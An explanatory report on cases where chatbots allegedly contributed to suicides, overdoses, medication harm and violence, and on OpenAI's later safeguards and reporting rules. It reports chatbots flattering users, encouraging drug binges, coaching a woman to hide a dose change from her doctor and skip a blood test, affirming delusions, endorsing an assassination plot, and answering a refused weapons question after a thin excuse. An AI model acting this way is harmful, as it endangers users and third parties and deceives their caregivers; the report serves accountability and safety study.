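Users who know that a chatbot can report them might also avoid mentioning suicide or move to an app with no safeguards, and then they would not even get a hotline number. Rottenberg kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, although nobody knows whether she did so because she feared the consequences. It is unclear how many users would react this way, but the number probably depends on whether they had any say in the reporting arrangement.

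Together, these objections rule out automatically sending the police to every user a system flags. They don't rule out alerting a person the user chose beforehand, and the case for alerting a parent by default when the user is a child is even stronger. Wilcox suggests that a trained person could join the conversation instead. That would avoid the surprise visit and the message to a relative, but a stranger would be reading the chat and someone would have to pay for a great many counsellors.

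### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since adopted limited versions of some of these ideas, along with changes to the models themselves.

| Date | Change | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Routing of sensitive chats to reasoning models | OpenAI's tests of the models, not of the routing |
| September 2025 | Parental controls with alerts | Two small tests by sellers of monitoring apps, with opposite results |
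| February 2026 | Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI's tests of newer models |
| May 2026 | Trusted Contact | Expert opinion and focus groups |
| May 2026 | Safety summaries across chats | OpenAI's internal tests |

OpenAI chose reasoning models for sensitive chats because they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The router can switch a chat to one of these models even if the user chose another, but this can only help if the router detects the crisis. Austin Gordon's mother says he was still talking to GPT-4o in the weeks before his death that autumn. If so, the router missed those chats, had not yet reached his account, or made too little difference.

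OpenAI released the parental controls on September 29, 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, a small team reviews the teenager's chat if software detects possible self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) promised that parents would get an email, text message and phone alert if reviewers saw acute distress. The company accepted that some alerts would be mistaken but argued that this was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) adds that parents don't see the conversation.

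Two companies that sell monitoring apps to parents have tested ChatGPT's safety alerts. In BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, a tester posed as a 13-year-old for several weeks and repeatedly sent suicidal messages, but triggered no alert. AirDroid received an alert within two minutes in June 2026. OpenAI may have improved the system between the tests, or the wording of the messages may have affected the results. AirDroid's result is a little more persuasive because it went against the company's commercial interest, but two minutes is remarkably fast for a process that includes human review. Neither test shows how well the system works across real families.

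Linking parent and teen accounts is voluntary, and Consumer Reports points out that a teenager can open another account or use ChatGPT without logging in. In February 2026, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" from families but gave no numbers.

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had already tried to retire the model when GPT-5 came out, but brought it back after some paying users said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had improved. The announcement didn't mention the lawsuits. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people, and they may have included some of the users most attached to the model.

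The withdrawal stopped GPT-4o from producing new replies in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that other companies could still build products on it. The allegations did not end either, since Mathias Habib's family says his most dangerous conversations took place in March.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced its safety summaries alongside training to recognise risk that builds up within a single long chat. It reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in such chats. It did not publish the starting rate, so the share of safe responses could have risen, for example, from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, leaving 40% or 10% of responses unsafe.

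Trusted Contact, which began rolling out on May 7, 2026, comes closest to what advocates of alerts want. An adult user names another adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message that includes none of the chat. They aim to decide in under an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The process still does not involve the police. A week earlier, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had described referrals to law enforcement only for risks to other people.

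People who have been suicidal seem to like the idea. In focus groups run by Whiteside's organisation, members of its peer support groups wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while thinking clearly. The participants had already learned to ask for help, though. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that a chatbot's prompt will persuade someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts and believes they are a burden.

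Many users may not even know that the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a journalist signed up as a new user, and ChatGPT never mentioned it. When she asked about it directly, the voice version suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature didn't yet work by voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but again gave no figures. Joshua Enneking, who allegedly spent hours waiting for someone to come, might well have used the feature, but Sophie Rottenberg would have had to name someone she was hiding her illness from.

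## Medicines and recreational drugs

Sam Nelson, a student in California, asked ChatGPT how to take drugs without overdosing. Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, asked it how to get through job interviews with a clearer head. Both died, apparently without intending to, so safeguards that look for suicidal intent had little to detect. Their questions also began much like ordinary health questions. Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day.

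### Information, harm reduction and personal plans

General information about a drug, such as what it treats, its common side effects and whether it slows breathing, is the same for every reader. Harm-reduction advice, such as not using a drug alone, is meant to reduce the danger for people who are going to use it anyway. A personal plan specifies what one person should take, combine or stop, and often how much and when.

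Personal plans carry the most risk because their safety depends on facts that a chatbot can't check, such as the state of someone's liver, what else is in their blood, how much tolerance they have and what a pill bought from a stranger contains. A doctor can order a test or read the patient's records, but a chatbot has only what the user types. It also can't be sure that the user is the one who will take the drug, and in rare cases the user may intend to poison someone else.

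A chatbot can ask questions, and often should, but the drug or illness may already have affected the user's judgment. People can have a seizure and not remember it, and drunk people are unreliable about how much they have drunk. People also leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. In a trial that Bean and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026, language models given a full written case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same cases named one only about a third of the time, partly because they gave incomplete descriptions.

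### Sam Nelson

Nelson was 18 when he first asked ChatGPT about drugs, in November 2023. He asked how much of a herbal product with opioid-like effects would get him high, and said he was trying not to overdose. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he replied, and closed the tab. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) opens with this exchange and draws on 18 months of chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the newspaper.

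He went on using ChatGPT for homework and computer problems, and kept returning to the subject of drugs. Over time it started to suggest doses, plan his binges and choose music to go with them. It answered one request with "Hell yes" and advised him to take more. Hours into another trip, he wrote that he might increase the amount next time, and ChatGPT called this "a rational and focused plan". He was using a version released in 2024, which his family's lawyers identify as GPT-4o. That version scored 32% on OpenAI's own test of realistic health conversations.

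Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to report that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose. ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. But the conversation continued for about ten hours, and the replies became less cautious. Nelson asked about his blurred vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs could be depressing his nervous system, then told him that what he felt was normal and would probably wear off. A model trained to please people is less likely to refuse such a request, but Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

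Shortly after midnight on May 31, 2025, Nelson asked whether a prescription sedative would ease his nausea from the herbal product. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and said he should take the sedative only if he had not had other depressants, such as alcohol. It still gave him a dose, and offered to help with further options, including a third drug, if he still felt sick in an hour. That afternoon, his mother found him dead at 19. The toxicology report listed the sedative, the herbal product and alcohol, with a blood alcohol level about one and a half times the usual US driving limit.

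SFGATE concludes that Nelson did not follow ChatGPT's advice, since he had been drinking. That seems a little generous to ChatGPT. The whole answer depended on whether he had been drinking, so ChatGPT should have asked about alcohol first instead of only mentioning it as a condition. He may also have taken a much stronger relative of the herbal product, in which case any amount ChatGPT gave him was a guess.

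Turner-Scott at first said that she didn't have the energy to sue. She and Nelson's stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on May 12, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Their claims remain allegations. In Tech Justice Law's press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers claims that ChatGPT recommended the drugs "without offering even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". The log does contain a warning. The lawyer may mean that ChatGPT never wrote the word "fatal", but anyone who read only the press release would think that it gave no warning at all.

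OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It told SFGATE that its models are designed to give factual information, refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, and encourage people to seek real-world support. It would not answer detailed questions on the record. Its usage policies forbid people to use ChatGPT for illicit activities or tailored medical advice. Those restrictions are close to right, but they apply to users, even though the model wrote the plans.

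### Should a chatbot answer questions about illegal drugs?

People will take drugs even if a chatbot refuses to discuss them. They can ask a dealer, search a forum or guess instead, and some will guess badly. Accurate information helps them avoid the worst mistakes. Public health services use similar reasoning when they give clean needles to people who inject drugs, and there is good evidence for needle exchanges. Virdi adds in *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose* that young people increasingly ask AI about drugs, so developers can't avoid the problem by hoping nobody will ask.

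Nelson's first exchange supports this argument. He gave a safety reason for his question, wrote that he had found little information online, and went on taking drugs after the refusal. The refusal only ended a conversation in which he might have learned something about the risks.

Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes how ChatGPT's refusals softened in the later logs and its advice became more specific, until it was openly encouraging him. It credited him with "good harm reduction instincts" while endorsing a larger amount. Harm reduction is supposed to lower people's risk, but this advice raised his while using the language of harm reduction.

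It is also not obvious that ChatGPT was a better source than a forum. SFGATE noticed that it described levels of intoxication in terms common on Reddit, so Nelson may have been getting forum advice in a doctor's tone, without the other users who might have objected. He trusted it more than he would have trusted a stranger's post. According to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), the complaint describes him swearing to his mother that ChatGPT had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right".

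His parents partly blame OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son*, the document instructed the model to inform people about topics such as drug use without influencing them or sounding preachy. The family has a point, since a model instructed not to change people's minds is less likely to talk a teenager out of a binge. But the worst replies, such as "Hell yes", broke the rule against influencing people.

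The logs can't show whether consistent refusal would have saved him. On the last night he already had the sedative and had thought of taking it before he asked, so he might have gone ahead after a bare refusal. A better reply would have explained the danger, asked what else he had taken and given no amount. It could also have referred him to a person, such as the staff of American poison centres, who answer calls day and night on 1-800-222-1222 and routinely ask about alcohol.

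The argument for answering therefore holds for general information and most harm-reduction advice, but not for planning someone's drug use. Critics can reply that a chatbot that starts by giving general information will drift into planning drug use over 18 months of conversation, and Nelson's logs support this. But the public cases can't show how often answering helps, or how often crisis referrals do.

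### Bowen Wan

Wan had severe epilepsy. The medicine that had controlled it for more than a decade stopped working, and in 2021 she went on medical leave from Amazon. She rarely left her apartment because she feared having a seizure among strangers. The drug lamotrigine eventually reduced her seizures to a few a month, but she felt it slowed her speech and thinking. She opened a ChatGPT account in early 2023 and by 2025 was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week, mostly in Chinese.

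The evidence about what ChatGPT wrote to her is unusually good. The New York Times had access to her entire chat history, about 270,000 messages over three years, for *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

The trouble started in May 2025, when Wan asked ChatGPT about a different medicine, an antidepressant she had recently been prescribed. ChatGPT sensibly suggested that she talk to her doctor about an alternative, then helped her write the request. Her epilepsy specialist agreed to the change but didn't understand why she wanted so little of the new drug. He told The New York Times that he hadn't known ChatGPT was helping to write her messages. When she asked whether she could take less than he prescribed and not tell him, ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that". It called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and claimed that some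 doctors tacitly allow it. Several medical professionals said they had never heard of the term, according to Harrison Dupré's *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (2026).

That November, Amazon laid her off. She needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she was afraid that the lamotrigine would hurt her interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. At times ChatGPT told her to consult a doctor, but it also gave her a schedule for stopping the drug entirely within weeks. The complaint alleges that before an appointment with her primary-care doctor, ChatGPT advised her not to mention the plan. She then declined a blood test that would have shown how little of the drug was left in her body, and ChatGPT praised her "very robust avoidance strategy", according to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*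 (Cara, 2026).

A blood test was one of the few ways to check whether the plan was safe. ChatGPT applauded her for avoiding it, which helped keep her from getting information that ChatGPT couldn't provide itself.

Her own reports were the only other check, and ChatGPT explained them away. She described trouble reading, and finding herself in bed with no memory of leaving the sofa, which resembled some of her earlier seizures. *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that ChatGPT told her that her brain was learning to regulate itself and that the gap was a "low-power mode" before sleep. In early February she fell silent for minutes during a phone call with her father, who had just begged her to listen to her doctors. The next day she asked ChatGPT whether this might not be so serious, and it told her not to worry so much about her health.

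The newspaper counted at least 158 occasions on which Wan voiced concern about cutting down. This is probably the most damaging number in the case, because it makes it hard to argue that she had made up her mind and only wanted help with the arithmetic. At the end of the log, she asked whether to go back on the drug and cut down more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay off it, writing, "You must persevere." That reply means ChatGPT can't be defended on the grounds that she would have stopped anyway and that a gradual reduction is safer than an abrupt one.

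Her last message was late on February 11, and a family friend found her body on February 14. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which doctors diagnose when someone with epilepsy dies and they find no other explanation. Poorly controlled seizures are the main known risk factor, so stopping an effective drug could well have contributed. But people who take their medicine as prescribed also die this way, and Wan was having seizures before she cut down. Her father also knew that she had sometimes changed her medicines on her own. The cause of her death is therefore less certain than the content of the chats, though this doesn't excuse the replies.

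Her parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on October 27, 2026, and the case joins the coordinated proceeding there. According to Law360, they allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. They also allege that it may have been less likely to refuse because she wrote in Chinese. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an early version that is no longer available. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT a day or so after she died. In a fuller reply published by 凤凰网, the company said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and asking for missing context. Both improvements would have helped Wan if they work in a conversation as long as hers.

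### The bromide poisoning and Tessa

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid, started hallucinating and tried to leave, and the doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. A blood test found bromide at more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide was once a common sedative, but poisoning with it is now so rare that many doctors have never seen a case.

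Once he had improved, the man said he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. He recovered after about three weeks in hospital. His doctors published the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025.

The medical evidence is excellent, since the laboratory result establishes the poisoning and his account of the salt explains it. But the doctors acknowledged that they never saw his chat log, and they could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 a similar question, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test makes his story plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the same question can get different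 replies.

Without the chat log, it is unclear who was at fault. If ChatGPT listed bromide as a substitute for chloride in an industrial use such as cleaning, it gave general information that the man turned into a disastrous plan. If he had said he was asking about food, the answer was dangerous advice. OpenAI responded to press questions by pointing to its terms, which say ChatGPT is not meant for treating any health condition, but the man may not have thought of his diet as treatment.

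Tessa's replies are clear, but no known injury resulted from them. Tessa was a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. In May 2023, shortly before the charity was due to close its human helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and told it about her history of an eating disorder. It recommended cutting calories and weighing herself regularly. This advice could have worsened the illness of many of Tessa's users, though it would be ordinary for most adults. A psychologist who tested Tessa got similar answers.

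The charity at first disputed Maxwell's account. After seeing her screenshots, it acknowledged that Tessa might have given harmful information and took the chatbot down on May 30. Researchers had designed Tessa to follow a fixed script, which couldn't have produced such replies. Cass, the company that operated it, had since added a feature that generated answers with AI, and the charity said it had not known about the feature. No chatbot could check a user's medical history, but Tessa was meant for people at risk of eating disorders, so that risk was known in advance.

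### How the evidence compares

| Case | Who has read the conversation | Evidence of injury | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Nelson, ChatGPT, GPT-4o | His mother, her lawyers and SFGATE | Toxicology report | What he would have taken without the last reply |
| Bowen Wan, ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Her parents, their lawyers and The New York Times | Official cause of death | Whether she would have lived on her medicine |
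| Man with bromide poisoning, ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Nobody but the patient, as far as is known | Blood test and hospital record | What ChatGPT wrote |
| Tessa, model unknown | Two testers, who published screenshots | None | Whether any ordinary user followed the advice |

Several other reports have weaker evidence than these. Gruber (2025) quotes a New York Times account in which ChatGPT told a man in a delusional spiral to give up two medicines and take more of a recreational drug. A woman told Futurism's *Psych World* that her sister stopped schizophrenia treatment after ChatGPT told her the diagnosis was wrong. A relative can usually see that someone has stopped taking a medicine, but without the chat log it is hard to know whether the chatbot suggested stopping or agreed with a decision the illness had already prompted.

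Advice to do nothing can also be dangerous. In a lawsuit covered by Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. No court has yet tested the claim.

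## Weapons and plans for violence

In most of the cases so far, the user was the person in danger. When a user wants to hurt somebody else, the victim has no part in the conversation and usually doesn't know about it. Police search the attacker's devices, and a prosecutor may describe the chats publicly in court long before anyone sues.

### Three roles and a counterfactual

A chatbot can contribute to violence in three ways. It can supply information, such as how a weapon works. It can endorse a plan by praising it or treating it as reasonable. It can also feed a delusion that makes violence seem justified, for instance by agreeing that a harmless relative is an enemy agent. One conversation can include all three, but a safeguard that stops one may miss the others. For example, a filter that looks for talk of weapons would miss a conversation that feeds a delusion without mentioning them.

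Arguments about the information a chatbot gave usually concern whether it added anything the person could not easily have found. That depends on the person and the moment. A fact from a public manual may add a good deal for someone who has ten minutes or doesn't know what to search for, even if it adds nothing for someone who has a free week and knows which manual to open. A chatbot can also combine facts from several places and work out why something has gone wrong, which a web page can't do. So the defence that the information was already public, though often true, doesn't settle whether the chatbot's answer helped.

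The defence that a search engine offers the same information doesn't apply when a chatbot endorses a plan for violence or reinforces a delusion. A search engine can lead someone to harmful pages, but it doesn't praise their plan or tell them their suspicions are correct.

### Las Vegas, Tallahassee and Prestatyn

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier, caused an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. He fatally shot himself just before the blast. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives and firearms. Because he had died, no court examined that evidence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. This is plausible, and a soldier probably knew more about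 the subject than most people who might ask.

In April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba on Florida State University's Tallahassee campus and wounded several other people. Chat logs show that Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting, had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and the timing of an attack. Shortly before the shooting began, ChatGPT helped him get his gun into working order.

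That last answer was probably in any owner's manual, but he needed it within minutes. Without it, he might have failed, given up, or found a video in thirty seconds, and nobody can say which. The log records when he asked, so the argument can be about a particular answer at a particular moment. A filter would have needed the whole conversation to judge the earlier questions, because many people in Florida ask about ammunition but very few also ask when to carry out an attack.

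Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened an investigation. The logs are good evidence of what Ikner asked. The widow's claim that OpenAI is responsible for the killing is still an allegation.

In Prestatyn, Wales, 18-year-old Tristan Roberts killed his mother, Angela Shellis, in the early hours of October 24, 2025. Beforehand, he had asked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to compare two common tools as murder weapons. It refused, then answered once he gave an innocent reason for asking. This account comes from the prosecutor, Andrew Thomas, who described DeepSeek's answer in court, according to a Guardian report relayed in DigiBanglaTech's *AI Misuse and Mental Health Crisis Exposed in UK Matricide Case*.

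Roberts pleaded guilty, so no defence lawyer tested the chat evidence at a trial. The judge gave him custody for life with a minimum of 22 and a half years. *Rex –v- Tristan Roberts Sentencing Remarks* (Rowlands, 2026) mentions weapons bought online over several weeks and hours of internet research into killing and hiding the evidence, but no chatbot. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for murdering his mother* (2026) does not mention one either. These omissions cast little doubt on the prosecutor's account, since a judge does not need to consider where Roberts did his research to decide how much blame he deserves.

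The information mattered less in this case than in the other two. Almost anyone could have made the comparison without help, and Roberts had bought several weapons. It is still a clear safeguard failure, because the model had refused the request as dangerous and then answered it after he gave an excuse that took him no effort.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, a royal protection officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. According to BBC (2023) coverage of his sentencing, he told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. He surrendered at once and hurt nobody.

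Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a character on the companion app Replika he regarded as his girlfriend. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes the character as actively encouraging the plot. When he discussed killing the Queen, it replied, "we have to find a way".

A lonely teenager had told his chatbot girlfriend about an assassination, and its reply treated the plan as a shared project. The reply contains no information that would help anyone reach a monarch, but a real girlfriend would probably have been horrified, or at least have asked what he meant. Prosecutors said that he had earlier applied for jobs that would have brought him close to the Royal Family, which suggests that he had the idea before he used the app and that Replika more likely strengthened his resolve.

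How much the chatbot's encouragement contributed to Chail's actions depends partly on his state of mind, which psychiatrists disagreed about. Nigel Blackwood, for the prosecution, told the court that Chail had no "fundamental breach with reality" and had planned carefully. Christian Brown, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, called the relationship with the chatbot, Sarai, "really pertinent" to a diagnosis of psychosis, the BBC reported. If Brown was right, Chail would have had difficulty treating the encouragement as a game.

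Chail had pleaded guilty, but the lawyers argued over this evidence in open court before Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him on October 5, 2023, so it is better tested than anything in a civil complaint. The judge imposed nine years in custody and five more on licence, and made directions under the Mental Health Act, according to the legal blogger obiterj (2023).

### Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, on August 5, 2025, and then died by suicide. The medical examiner confirmed both deaths. Most of the public evidence about his use of ChatGPT comes from videos of his conversations with it that he had posted on Instagram and YouTube.

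He called the chatbot Bobby and considered it his best friend. When he suggested that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, it replied that it believed him. It agreed that a receipt from a Chinese restaurant contained hidden symbols connected with his mother and a demon. It also told him that his risk of being deluded was "near zero", which may be the most harmful reply because it dismissed the doubt that could have led him to a doctor.

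The chats he posted contain no discussion of killing his mother. His troubles also predate ChatGPT, with police reports of drinking and suicide threats going back to 2018. But a person convinced that his mother is poisoning him can become violent without anyone suggesting it. The videos also show only what he chose to post, and someone proud of his discoveries would probably post the replies that agreed with him.

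The bank that administers Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. Jonathan Gavalas's alleged mission near Miami's airport also involved delusion, but he harmed only himself. In a third case, in Maine, a state forensic psychologist testified in court that a man who killed his wife in February 2025 had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed she had become part machine. These details don't establish what the chatbot wrote to him.

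| Case | Product | Role | Main evidence of the chatbot's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Information | Police statement |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | ChatGPT | Information | Chat logs, civil complaint |
| Prestatyn, October 2025 | DeepSeek | Information | Prosecutor's account in court |
| Windsor, December 2021 | Replika | Endorsement | Evidence at a sentencing hearing |
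| Greenwich, August 2025 | ChatGPT | Delusion | The killer's own videos, civil complaint |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | ChatGPT | Information and endorsement, both alleged | Magazine reports, court filings, company letter |

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

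In June 2025 she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, The Wall Street Journal reported. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers read it. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to call the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed the account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on the company's behalf, O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

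The magazine Mother Jones later reported that the banned account had asked for advice about a mass killing at a famous shopping mall. If so, the messages gave the reviewers a place and a type of attack, though perhaps no date. The Canadian Press notes in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised her on getting round its own safeguards and gave her tactical information about shootings. It also allegedly praised a gun accessory she had made with a 3D printer as "super cute", then helped her improve it. If so, it gave her both information and endorsement. The defence that everything is already online looks weakest for the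 help with the accessory, because that help addressed a problem in an object only she had.

OpenAI's motion to dismiss the resulting lawsuits became public in largely unredacted form on December 7, 2026. In it, the company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company also disputes that an update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. It says that after a series of cautious replies, she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another AI tool, and cut her use by more than 90%. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) notes that in making these arguments, OpenAI does not deny that ChatGPT wrote the replies in question.

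The 1,800 refusals suggest that OpenAI's safeguards often worked. They also mean that one user made that many requests which the company's own model treated as unacceptable. After the first ban, this pattern did not lead anyone at OpenAI to her second account. Like the referral count in Adam Raine's case, the total doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't refuse.

OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the attack but did not mention the flagged chats, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. After the story broke, federal ministers summoned the company to Ottawa. Justice Minister Sean Fraser called the meeting "disappointing" and threatened to impose changes if OpenAI didn't make them. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police. In September, British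 Columbia sued OpenAI, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. The federal police investigation continues.

Survivors have also sued in California. They claim that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The parties dispute what OpenAI knew, but not that it decided against warning anyone. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argues the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses are. The province's own choice to sue in California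 makes that argument less persuasive.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the chat logs and ordered their release on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations about making explosives or other weapons stay sealed, which is sensible, but they would be the best evidence on the counterfactual question.

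### When should a company report a user?

OpenAI's old rule for reporting accounts required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that represents Adam Raine's parents. O'Leary's letter of February 26, 2026 describes a looser rule, under which reviewers no longer expect a user to reveal the target, the means and the timing, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. O'Leary concedes that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. O'Leary also promises a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

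According to the letter, the new criteria date from "several months" earlier, so OpenAI had probably begun loosening the rule before the shooting. The change didn't help, because nobody at the company had noticed the second account.

One argument for reporting more readily is that few attackers give a chatbot a date and an address, so a rule that requires all the details will miss most real plans. Missing one can mean eight deaths. Police may also have information that the company lacks. According to Israel National News, officers had been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI didn't know about the guns, and its chat records hadn't reached the police. Neither the guns nor the chats were enough to predict a massacre, but together they might have prompted someone to visit and ask better questions.

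However, those earlier visits hadn't prevented the attack, and another might not have either. The June chats also took place eight months before the attack, so they were arguably not evidence of an "imminent" threat.

A more general objection is that very few people who write about violence commit any. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users will carry out a serious attack in the next year. A detector that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other users would raise about 120,000 false alarms, or more than 1,300 for each attacker it caught. Sending all of those to the police would be unworkable. But if human reviewers could throw out 99% of the false alarms without losing any real ones, police worldwide would receive about 1,300 reports a year. Ninety of those, or about one in 14, would concern future attackers, which most detectives would consider a good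 enough ratio to investigate.

Reviewers may struggle to identify real threats that accurately, because crime writers, gamers and angry teenagers produce much the same text as someone planning an attack. OpenAI's staff disagreed about Van Rootselaar. Mistakes would harm the people wrongly reported. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person when officers arrive unannounced. That seems minor compared with eight deaths, but careless reviewers would inflict it on hundreds of innocent people for every attacker. A police visit prompted by Soelberg's chats would also have confirmed his belief that he was under surveillance, though it might have saved his mother.

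As with suicide, users who fear being reported can switch to another chatbot or run some models on a home computer, where no company monitors them. This weakens the case for reporting only slightly, because people planning violence often make mistakes, and one user returned to the company that had banned her.

OpenAI's legal argument is that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" would when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The argument has some merit, because a therapist has training and a few dozen patients, while OpenAI has more than a billion users whom it has never met. The company can't reasonably be expected to spot every threat among that many users, but their number is a poor excuse in a case that a dozen employees had already read and discussed.

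For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to alert the authorities about a user. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, writes that no clear legal framework requires them to do so and that they face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. A company can also change a voluntary rule without anyone outside noticing. O'Leary's letter promises work on transparency about police referrals but gives no figures, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many users it now reports each year.

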